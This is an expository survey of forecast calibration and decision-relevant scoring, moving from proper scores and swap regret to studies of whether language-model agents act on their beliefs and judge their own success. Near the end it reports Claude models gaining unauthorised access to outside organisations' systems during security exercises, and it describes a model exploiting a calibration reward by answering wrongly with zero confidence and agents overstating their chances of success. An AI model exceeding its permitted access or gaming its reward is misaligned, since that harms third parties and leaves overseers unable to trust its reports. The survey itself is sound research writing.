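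An evaluator who knows roughly which thresholds matter can leave out the rest. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives a Brier score restricted to a chosen range of thresholds, partly to answer medical statisticians who objected that the ordinary version averages over thresholds no doctor would use. If the courier's road always takes between 16 and 25 minutes, the threshold is between 0.2 and 0.5. Over that range, the pessimistic forecaster's error has no effect, while the optimistic forecaster's error adds an average of 0.6 minutes a trip.

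If nobody knows the range, an evaluator can plot each forecaster's loss at every threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) introduced this plot, called a *Murphy diagram*. A forecaster whose curve is never above another's is at least as good under every proper score. The curves for the courier's two forecasters cross, since the pessimistic one is better for thresholds between 0.25 and 0.5 and the optimistic one between 0.5 and 0.75. Which forecaster scores better therefore depends on the proper score used.

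A forecaster with a good average score can even be worse for a particular agent than the base rate. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, consider an event that happens half the time and a forecaster who always states 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always states 0.5. An agent bets on or against the event each round, and a correct bet wins 0.9 if the event happens and 0.1 if it doesn't, while a wrong bet loses the same amount. The agent should therefore bet on the event whenever its probability is above 0.1. It earns 0.4 a round using the base rate, because it always bets on the event, but only 0.3 using the forecaster with the better score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded proper score rules out such cases.

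### What calibration guarantees

Gopalan and Hu proved that an agent whose only information is a calibrated forecast can do no better than trust it. So it can't gain by following a fixed rule for replacing its actions, such as taking the road whenever it would have taken the bridge. An agent's *swap regret* is the most it could gain from any such rule.

In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that forecasts are calibrated exactly when every agent that trusts them has zero swap regret, whatever its payoffs. If events forecast at 0.25 happen half the time, an agent with enough actions to respond differently to each forecast will get a lower payoff by trusting the forecast than by correcting it.

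Zero swap regret in one agent is much weaker evidence. With the optimistic forecaster and a 20-minute road, the courier takes the bridge every day. The only swap is to take the road every day, which would raise the average trip from 13 minutes to 20, so the courier's swap regret is zero. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, use a stricter measure that lets the replacement action depend on the forecast. This measure counts the minute a trip that the courier would save by taking the road when the forecast is 0.25. They prove that this stricter regret equals the miscalibration part of a proper score built from the agent's payoffs.

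A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. Foster and Vohra also proved that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent who knows its method. The forecaster has to pick its forecasts partly at random, because an opponent who could predict its forecasts of rain could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise.

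Foster and Hart separate the loss from miscalibration from the loss from missing information. Compared with an agent that makes the best use of both the forecast and some extra signal, the total loss is

regret + the value that the signal adds to the forecast.

Suppose the signal is a wind report. When the road takes 20 minutes, the courier averages 13 minutes with either forecaster, although 12 is possible. The base-rate forecaster has no regret, but a wind report would save the courier a minute on average. The optimistic forecaster already distinguishes windy days from calm ones, so the report would add nothing, and the whole extra minute is regret.

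### Measures built around decisions

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), Zhao, Kim and colleagues consider a company that sells one skin-disease model to many hospitals with different treatments. They call a model *decision-calibrated* for a set of payoffs and decision rules if each rule's average loss, calculated from the forecasts alone, matches its real average loss. A hospital whose payoffs are in the set then knows in advance how well it will do on average, which is useful because it may never learn what happened to some patients. If the set also includes the best rule for each of the payoffs, a hospital can't gain by following a rule designed for another hospital's payoffs.

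Whether the test detects an error depends on which decision rules it includes. A courier that puts the chance of closure at 0.5 every day takes the 20-minute road and correctly predicts its own travel time, but its regret is 7 minutes because the bridge really averages 13. The test exposes the error only if it includes the rule "take the bridge", which the courier expects to average 25 minutes. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which applies decision calibration to weather forecasts, therefore recommends looking at the actual loss from decisions as well as the gap between expected and actual loss.

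Zhao and colleagues limit the number of actions because full calibration is too hard to check when there are many possible outcomes. The number of distinct forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of diseases, and a full check needs enough data about each forecast. If every hospital chooses among a limited number of treatments, the data required grows much more slowly.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose *U-calibration error*, the most that any agent with bounded payoffs could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of the base rate. They show that it can be estimated to within a factor of two by checking only agents that each act when the forecast passes a single threshold. Forecasts with a low U-calibration error are safe to use, but they may not be calibrated. Suppose an event never happens after a forecast of 0.25 and always happens after a forecast of 0.75. Every agent does at least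 as well with these forecasts as with a base rate of 0.5, so the U-calibration error is zero. But an agent that prepares only when the forecast is at least 0.8 would never prepare, even when the event is certain.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, compare the forecasts with corrected versions of themselves. For a single task, they measure how much an agent would gain if someone replaced each forecast with the frequency at which it comes true. The *calibration decision loss*, or CDL, is the largest such gain over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

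ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE,

where ECE is the expected calibration error.

The CDL can be much smaller than the ECE because an error changes an agent's choice between two actions only when the threshold for switching lies between the forecast and the true probability, and one threshold may do so for only a few forecasts. Suppose a forecaster uses ten equally common forecasts, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and each event is 5 percentage points more likely than stated. The ECE is 0.05, but any given threshold falls between the forecast and the truth for at most one of the ten forecasts. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent with two actions loses at most 0.1 each time it trusts that forecast, or 0.01 on average over all ten. A more general result by Hu and Wu gives the same limit for agents with more actions, so the CDL is at most 0.01.

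CDL is a good measure for a forecaster that serves unknown users. For an agent with a known goal, it has the same weakness as ECE, because it gives the courier's pessimistic and optimistic forecasters the same score. The single-task version distinguishes them, with losses of 0 and 1 minute for the 20-minute road.

### Estimating calibration from limited data

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show some expected calibration error (ECE) in a finite sample. If it makes 100 forecasts, with ten in each of ten bins, chance alone will produce an average ECE of about 0.10. With 1,000 forecasts in each bin, the average falls to about 0.01. ECE is an average of absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins don't cancel. Using fewer bins reduces this noise but lets more of the real errors cancel within a bin. An evaluator can estimate the noise by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the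 stated probabilities and calculating the ECE each time.

CDL has a more serious version of this problem. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Because no forecast repeats, someone could replace each one in hindsight with its outcome, 0 or 1. The measured CDL is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample.

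Two recent measures avoid this in different ways. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, group forecasts into ranges, because a doctor rarely needs to distinguish a 73% risk from a 74% risk but may need to know whether it exceeds 80%. Their *cutoff calibration error* is the largest value, over all ranges of forecasts, of

|average of (outcome − forecast), counting forecasts outside the range as zero|.

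It limits how much a decision-maker with two actions could gain by remapping the forecasts without reversing their order. Bairaktari and colleagues remove the restriction on order with a version of CDL that rounds the forecasts to a grid, chosen so that the rounding error roughly balances the calibration error. The guarantee then holds for agents that round the forecasts the same way before acting.

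| Measure | Remappings covered | Data needed to halve the sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | All | No amount is enough in general |
| ECE with a suitable number of bins | All, if the agent acts on binned forecasts | 8 times as much |
| Cutoff calibration error | Those that keep the order of the forecasts | 4 times as much |
| Rounded CDL | All, if the agent acts on rounded forecasts | Slightly more than 4 times as much |

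Rare events require far more data to estimate. An evaluator needs about 140 crossings to estimate a 10% closure rate to within half its value with 95% confidence. For an event with a rate of one in 1,000, the same relative precision takes about 15,000.

How precisely the agent needs to know a probability depends on the threshold at which its decision changes. Suppose, as before, that a fall into the river delays the courier by 10,000 minutes. The bridge is then faster on average than a 20-minute road only if the chance of a fall is below about 0.0007. After n crossings without a fall, the 95% upper limit on that chance is about 3/n, so it takes about 4,300 such crossings to justify using the bridge. A thousand would leave the decision open, even though a model that put the chance of a fall at zero would have predicted every crossing correctly.

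### Predictions many steps ahead

A model can be calibrated for each step and badly wrong about a sequence of steps. Suppose the bridge is closed throughout 10% of ten-day periods and open throughout the rest. A model that assigns a 0.1 probability to closure each day, independently, is calibrated for single days. But it gives the bridge a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of staying open for a whole period, when the true chance is 90%. An agent deciding whether to accept a ten-day contract needs a model that is calibrated about ten-day outcomes.

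*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured how calibration changes with prediction length in a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulator uses five networks and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If that measure were correct and the errors followed a normal distribution, 68% of errors would be within one standard deviation. The actual share was 16% for a single step and 4.6% over 100 steps, which is two seconds of movement.

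The disagreement still tended to be larger for worse predictions, and its rank correlation with the error over 100 steps was 0.90. This is useful to a planner that penalises uncertain plans. The planner could increase the penalty to compensate if the disagreement were always too small by the same factor, but the correction needed grew from 6.6-fold at one step to 31-fold over 100 steps and 42-fold over 368, so no single factor would work.

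This happened partly because the program gave all five networks the same averaged prediction as the input for the next step, which kept their disagreement from building up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Applying a separate correction for each prediction length brought the share close to the expected 68%. But large errors, which matter most for safety, were still too common. Only 84% of errors over 100 steps were within two standard deviations, compared with the expected 95%. Corrections of this kind gave mixed results on recordings that a model hadn't seen in training. Singh did not train a robot controller, so the effect on decisions is unknown.

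Long predictions also take more data to test. The 10,000 recorded steps contained only 20 separate stretches of 400 steps, and overlapping stretches aren't independent evidence. Some comparisons had only four separate stretches. If two models are equally good, there is still a one in eight chance that one will beat the other on all four.

Other kinds of model show similar problems. In *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), calibration error generally grew as the model predicted further ahead from its own output, even after recalibration. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) tested language models on sequences of numbers from physical equations. As the models predicted further ahead, both their confidence and their errors grew.

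### Scoring only the beliefs an agent acts on

A world model predicts the result of every available action, but the agent sees the result of only the action it takes. Suppose the courier forecasts a 20% chance of bridge closure on each of 50 days and a 60% chance on each of another 50, when the true chance is always 20%. If the road takes 20 minutes, the courier takes the bridge on the first 50 days and the road on the rest. If it records closures only when it takes the bridge, its record shows perfect calibration because the 60% forecasts are never scored. Those forecasts are badly wrong and add an average of 4 minutes to each trip on the days it makes them.

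An evaluator can find this error by making the robot take the bridge on a random sample of the days when it would have taken the road. Ten such trips would include about two closures. If the 60% forecast were right, the chance of two or fewer would be only about 1%. To estimate calibration over all 100 days, the evaluator should count each of these ten trips five times, since they represent 50 days. Random trials like these are reasonable when the risk is a delay, but not when the action might destroy the robot.

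Calibrated forecasts can also be too optimistic for the options an agent selects. Suppose the courier must choose between two bridges. Each has a 10% chance of being closed in calm weather and a 50% chance in stormy weather, and the two kinds of weather are equally common. A separate sensor at each bridge identifies the weather correctly 80% of the time. The calibrated forecast for a bridge is 18% if its sensor indicates calm and 42% if it indicates a storm. When the sensors disagree, the courier picks the bridge with the 18% forecast, but that bridge is closed 30% of the time because the conflicting readings leave calm and stormy weather equally likely.

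This is a small example of the optimizer's curse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a model that is well calibrated on average may be poorly calibrated for the plans its planner selects. Evaluators therefore need to score the forecasts for selected plans separately. Recalibrating each bridge's forecast separately wouldn't help the courier, because each one is already calibrated. The courier has to combine the two sensor readings, which would give both bridges a forecast of 30% whenever the sensors disagree.

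## Whether language-model agents act on what they believe

A calibration score helps explain an agent's results only if it covers the beliefs the agent acts on. When a language-model agent does badly, it may have misjudged the situation, or judged it correctly and still chosen a bad action. Researchers measure beliefs and actions separately to tell these apart. They have found good evidence that language models often choose badly despite having good information. The evidence that agents succeed despite poor beliefs is weaker, because it is often unclear whether the agents used the beliefs that the researchers measured.

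### Games with hidden information

Sobotka and colleagues tested models on three types of game. In the simplest, a model and an opponent repeatedly choose between two actions, A and B. The model sees the payoffs and the record of past rounds, and has to work out how often the opponent plays each action. The other two are a three-player version of poker with 20 cards and The Chameleon, a party game in which every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

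The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three models whose activations anyone can read. The researchers used probes to decode each model's belief about a hidden fact from its activations just before it chose an action, and asked the model for the same fact in a separate prompt. The models' answers beat the decoded beliefs in only one of the five comparisons, the one about the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method because they couldn't train an ordinary probe.

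To check that the probes weren't computing the answers themselves, the researchers trained the same kind of simple predictor on the information in the prompt. It was nearly as good as the probes at estimating how often the opponent played each action, which only requires counting. But it did no better than chance at identifying which of two described types the opponent belonged to, while the probes did much better, so the model must have done some of that inference.

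The researchers then calculated what each model would have earned in the two-action games by choosing the best action according to its decoded belief. This strategy would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's actual play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and acting on its decoded belief would have gained about 96% of the rest. Acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more than their actual play.

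Some of this loss comes from failing to compare payoffs rather than from failing to use beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of these games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model needs no belief about the opponent to choose correctly in that half, but a gain in 95% of all the games means that the models lost something in most of that half too.

Llama was also biased towards the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 90% when that action was called A, but a much lower one when it was called B. Llama still favored A when the researchers listed B first. Putting the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

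To test whether the models used the decoded beliefs, the researchers altered the activations to suggest a different opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, it had no clear effect on gpt-oss. The models may act partly on representations that the probes didn't capture.

### What reasoning changes

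The models in those games had to respond with only an action, so they could not reason in writing first. Okcu and colleagues compared choices made with and without written reasoning. They analysed 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss 20B in a small grid world, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated the probability of each possible state, meaning the agent's position and whether it had the key or had opened the door. The researchers inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each state.

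They then split the loss from each action into two parts. Let v(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and let E be the average over states according to the decoded belief. For the action a that the agent took,

E[max v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)] = R + I,

where both maxima below, like this one, run over all the available actions a′:

R = max E[v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

I = E[max v(s, a′)] − max E[v(s, a′)].

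R is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the action that the agent's own belief favours. I is the value of knowing the true state before choosing. Their sum, which the researchers call expected local regret, is the agent's expected loss relative to an agent that knows the state. Unlike ordinary regret, it depends on the agent's decoded belief.

For example, suppose the courier robot believes the bridge is closed with probability 0.1 but takes the 20-minute road. If it knew each day whether the bridge was open, it would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 minutes, so its expected local regret is 20 − 11 = 9 minutes. Without that knowledge, its best choice is the bridge, which averages 13 minutes. So R is 20 − 13 = 7 minutes, and I is 13 − 11 = 2 minutes.

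| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected local regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by 43%, even though the decoded belief became less precise. On states not used to train the probes, the probe's best guess at the agent's position was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without improving the beliefs.

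However, a vaguer belief can shrink the gap without any change in behavior. If the courier robot's decoded belief rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and it still takes the road, R falls from 7 minutes to 1 and I rises from 2 to 6. The real results follow the same pattern. The position estimates may also have become vaguer because of where the probes were applied, since the model could see the whole grid at every step and had little reason to be unsure of its position.

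The values are also a weak point, because the researchers inferred them from the model's actions. R therefore measures departures from the model's usual preferences, not lost reward. The inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's actions without reasoning and 45% after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A test that doesn't depend on those values gives clearer evidence. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, asked which action it preferred, and asked six questions about the current state, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a best action to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of them. Some of these may be planning mistakes, since knowing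 where the walls are isn't enough to find the shortest route.

The written reasoning strongly influenced the action. When the researchers gave the model one grid along with reasoning about a different one, it assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched the reasoning and only 13% to 17% to the action it had chosen for the actual grid.

### Agents with an exact simulator

Probes leave some doubt about what an agent knew when it acted. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, avoided this problem by giving agents an exact simulator of the task, in which they could try any action and see its result before acting. The researchers tested nine models that can interpret images on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and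 pushing boxes into position in the puzzle game Sokoban.

| Model | Attempts in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models, raised it for two and left one unchanged. But GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake, where a single wrong step ends the attempt. Agents performed worse, however, when the researchers forced them to simulate every action first than when simulation was optional.

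When answering questions about still images, some models used a simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never used one. The researchers supplied a video generator as the simulator because an exact one isn't possible for still images.

Agents often misread the simulator's predictions, kept testing actions without making progress, or used a simulation only to confirm their first guess. Qian and colleagues classified these failures with help from GPT-4o, so the classification is approximate. They also trained the smallest Qwen model on 531 examples of correct simulator use, which raised its success rate on the frozen lake task from 45% to only 48%.

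In the procedure the researchers describe, each simulated action also uses up one of a limited number of steps, so an agent could do worse simply because it had fewer steps left for real actions. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in agents that can check the state of their environment. More checking can make their beliefs more accurate but leave too few steps to finish the task. In that study, task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2% when the choice of what to check ignored the agent's uncertainty. An agent like this may act sensibly on its beliefs but use too many steps improving them.

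### Stronger models

In simple games, newer models' actions match their beliefs much more closely than older models' do. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its expected payoff by acting on its stated belief in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, showed little bias towards either letter. The researchers couldn't read these models' activations, so they compared actions only with stated beliefs.

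In longer tasks, a large gap can remain between what a model believes and what it does. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 as managers of a simulated electronics importer. Over 26 weeks, each model had to infer hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, from noisy weekly figures. It then placed an order and explained what it thought was happening. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15 a unit and took one week, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

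The researchers compared each model with two programs. One ignores warning signs and always orders enough to bring stock up to a fixed target. The other uses Bayes' rule to track the hidden problems from the same information the model receives, then simulates possible futures to choose an order. On the study's scale, the simple program scores 0 and the Bayesian one scores 1.

Across 50 scenarios, all four models identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two of them scored lower than the program that ignored the warning signs, even though they identified problems slightly faster than the models that beat it.

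In scenarios with prolonged port congestion, the models ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem. Some of these shortages may have been unavoidable, because the models were more likely to notice severe problems. The two lowest-scoring models had the fewest shortages in such weeks. Judging by their records, they probably spent more preventing shortages than the shortages would have cost.

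Deb and Krishnan argue that a model's shortfall against the Bayesian program measures how poorly the model acts, because both see the same information. But the program also has the exact probabilities that problems will start, continue or end, while the models have only a description in words. A model could correctly identify port congestion and still badly misjudge how long it would last, which is an error in its world model. A high detection rate also doesn't rule out false alarms. The comparison with the simple program is better evidence, because two models gained nothing overall from mostly correct diagnoses.

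### Poor beliefs and good results

An agent with poor beliefs can succeed if it doesn't rely on them. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) gives an example from Regent Chess, a variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The king is royal at first, but from their fourth turn players can secretly transfer that status to another piece, and can do so again after 15 more moves. On each turn, the model chose a move and stated probabilities for which enemy piece was royal.

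Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, played 80 games against a fixed chess program. In 62 of its captures, it had assigned at least a 50% probability that the captured piece was royal. If the model had been calibrated, at least 31 of those pieces would have been royal on average, but only one was (0 of 22 in the first set of games and 1 of 40 in the second).

Captured pieces are a biased sample, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the royal one. But Gemini also did badly when Joshi scored its forecasts on every turn after the opening. Its Brier score was 0.06 to 0.07 worse than it would have been if it had given every remaining enemy piece an equal chance of being the royal one.

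Nothing else Joshi tried, including a program with full access to the game's internal state, reliably beat the equal-chance forecast against this opponent. Gemini's mistake was therefore to give forecasts that were more confident than the available information could support.

In one game, Gemini gave one square a 70% chance of holding the royal piece, another 20% and a third none. It captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece happened to be the royal one. Joshi reports no win rates, so this game shows that such wins are possible but not how common they are. On turns when Gemini named at least two candidates and made a capture, 74% of the captures were on squares it hadn't named, about the rate expected by chance. Its stated beliefs seem to have had little to do with which pieces it captured.

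Joshi also counted high-confidence captures for four other setups:

| Model | Correct | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9% to 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a longer output limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5% to 78.5% |

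The last two intervals include 50%, so these captures don't establish that Gemini 3.1 Pro, or Gemini 3 Flash with the longer limit, was overconfident. The study has a single author, tested only Flash-Lite thoroughly, and used one opponent that never adapted.

An agent can also choose well without forming the belief researchers look for. In one version of the two-action game, Sobotka and colleagues told the models that the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. The probes identified the type less accurately than in simpler versions, but Llama chose the best action 94% of the time. The researchers suggest it may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves. If so, it didn't need to know the opponent's type, just as the courier can choose a route from past travel times without knowing why the bridge closes.

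### Training on false predictions

The best test of whether an agent can succeed with poor predictions is to change its predictions on purpose. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They trained one version by rewarding it when its prediction of what it would observe after an action resembled the actual observation. For a second version, they compared the prediction with an observation from a different moment instead. They gave a third version random rewards.

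| Training | Correct predictions | Success with a list of possible actions | Success without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse but tripled its success rate when it had a list of possible actions. Training on true observations worked slightly better with the list but worse without it. Most of the improvement therefore didn't come from learning to predict correctly.

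The trained models considered more alternatives and got stuck less often. With the list, the untrained model spent 25% of its steps repeating a cycle of actions, compared with 2% to 3% for the three versions in the table. In one task, the version trained on mismatched observations had to heat an apple. It reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work because the apple wasn't already inside, but tried it anyway and completed the task.

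In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, prediction accuracy fell from 72% with true observations to 10% with mismatched ones, and the success rate fell from 1.7% to 1.1%. Both success rates are too low to show much about how prediction affects performance.

Che and colleagues provide the strongest evidence here that an agent can improve while its predictions get worse. But they scored each prediction as right or wrong, so they measured accuracy, not calibration. They also asked for predictions and actions in different prompts, so the false training may have taught the model to give wrong answers when asked for a prediction without damaging the knowledge it used to choose actions.

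## What agents believe about their own success and surroundings

An agent that works alone for hours has to judge whether its work has succeeded, so that it knows when to stop, check or ask for help. It also has to judge what kind of situation it is in, because an action that is harmless in a simulation may do real damage outside one. Language-model agents have made serious mistakes in both kinds of judgment.

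### Predicting success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents make substantial changes to existing software. One agent wrote each solution, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points along the way, or after seeing the finished solution. In another version, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs in the solution before giving its estimate.

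| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The estimates made beforehand scored between 0.53 and 0.64, and those made afterwards between 0.51 and 0.58. Seeing plausible code may have made the agents more confident without helping them tell successes from failures, but each model solved so few tasks that these differences could be due to chance.

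Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at the three-quarter mark, which was below its true success rate. The estimate fell by 46 percentage points on tasks it went on to solve and by 38 on those it failed, so the decline did not help identify failures.

Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for good solutions (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points). Recalibrating the original estimates worked better, reducing the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the bug search. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, which suggests they found some real faults, but the difference could be chance. Even after the bug search, the three models' Brier scores (0.31, 0.51 and 0.26) were worse than they would have been if each model had always stated its own success rate (0.23,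 0.17 and 0.20).

An agent's inflated estimate of its own success doesn't make its code any worse, but it can lead the agent to skip checking the code, just as the courier that was too sure the bridge was open didn't phone ahead.

### Search engines and code interpreters

Tools can change an agent's confidence as well as its ability. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model. The first answered directly, the second had instructions for using a tool, and the third had also been trained with it. The table shows each version's average stated confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

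| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructions only | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search engine | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search engine | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code interpreter | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code interpreter | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The researchers suggest that a search engine almost always returns something that looks relevant, while faulty code often produces an error message. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and the two groups of questions also differ in subject.

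The table covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show that search worsened calibration overall. On Natural Questions, the share of correct answers rose from 15.5% without the tool to 43.1% after training. If the model was about 88% confident on all its answers without the tool, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 percentage points. After training, its calibration error was 0.53. Search probably narrowed the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, but made the model more confident in its remaining mistakes.

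### Training an agent to predict its own failures

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to state better probabilities of success in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent wrote an action and then its confidence, c, that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, the program set Y to 1 for success or 0 for failure and rewarded every confidence stated along the way with

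1 − (c − Y)².

This turns the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, into a reward, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. The agent attempted each task six times and also got a reward for succeeding when its other attempts failed.

Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different calibration rewards, and a control version rewarded for success and for writing its confidence in the right format.

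| | Untrained | Control | Four calibrated versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

This is direct evidence that calibration and effectiveness can change separately. The calibration reward greatly reduced the error in the agent's stated confidence, while its success rate hardly changed. Che and colleagues had found that success rose while predictions got worse. However, Hathidara's control version was also rewarded for success and didn't become more successful, so the training may have been too light to change the success rate. The agent also stated its confidence after choosing each action, and nothing required it to use that number,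 so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would perform if it acted on better estimates.

Much of the improvement came from learning how rare success was. Successful attempts were shorter than failed ones, so they made up only 5.7% of all steps. A forecaster that always predicted 5.7% would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. But the trained agents also got better at telling successes from failures. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

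The agents improved mainly at recognising which tasks they would fail, and they were better at this from the first step, before they had seen the result of any action. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step, so the agent learns that tasks of that kind go badly. It learns much less about what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. A courier trained this way might know to refuse parcels for a certain district, but not when to abandon a trip that is going wrong.

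TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, was a partial exception because training did help the agent tell good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps. But the agent's success rate also rose, from 14.6% to 26.2%, so this result doesn't separate the two properties as cleanly.

Rewarding calibration can also damage performance. Xuan and colleagues tried giving a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting (c − Y)² from its score. On Natural Questions, the smallest model's calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its share of correct answers fell from 43% to 22%. The arithmetic suggests why. A calibrated model with a chance p of being right expects a reward of

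p − p(1 − p) = p².

Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01, so the model gains little from trying harder on difficult questions. It can do almost as well by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The researchers then changed the reward so that any correct answer earned more than any wrong one. The share of correct answers rose to 45.5%, and the calibration error was 0.30. Hathidara's reward balanced success and calibration in much the same way as the original reward, which caused the problem, so the risk must also depend on the task, the model or the amount of training.

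### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

Even a small chance that an agent is wrong about its situation can change what it should do. Suppose an action gains an agent 1 point if its surroundings are simulated but does 1,000 points of harm if they are real. The agent should act only if the chance that they are real is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so an agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should not act.

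Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth.

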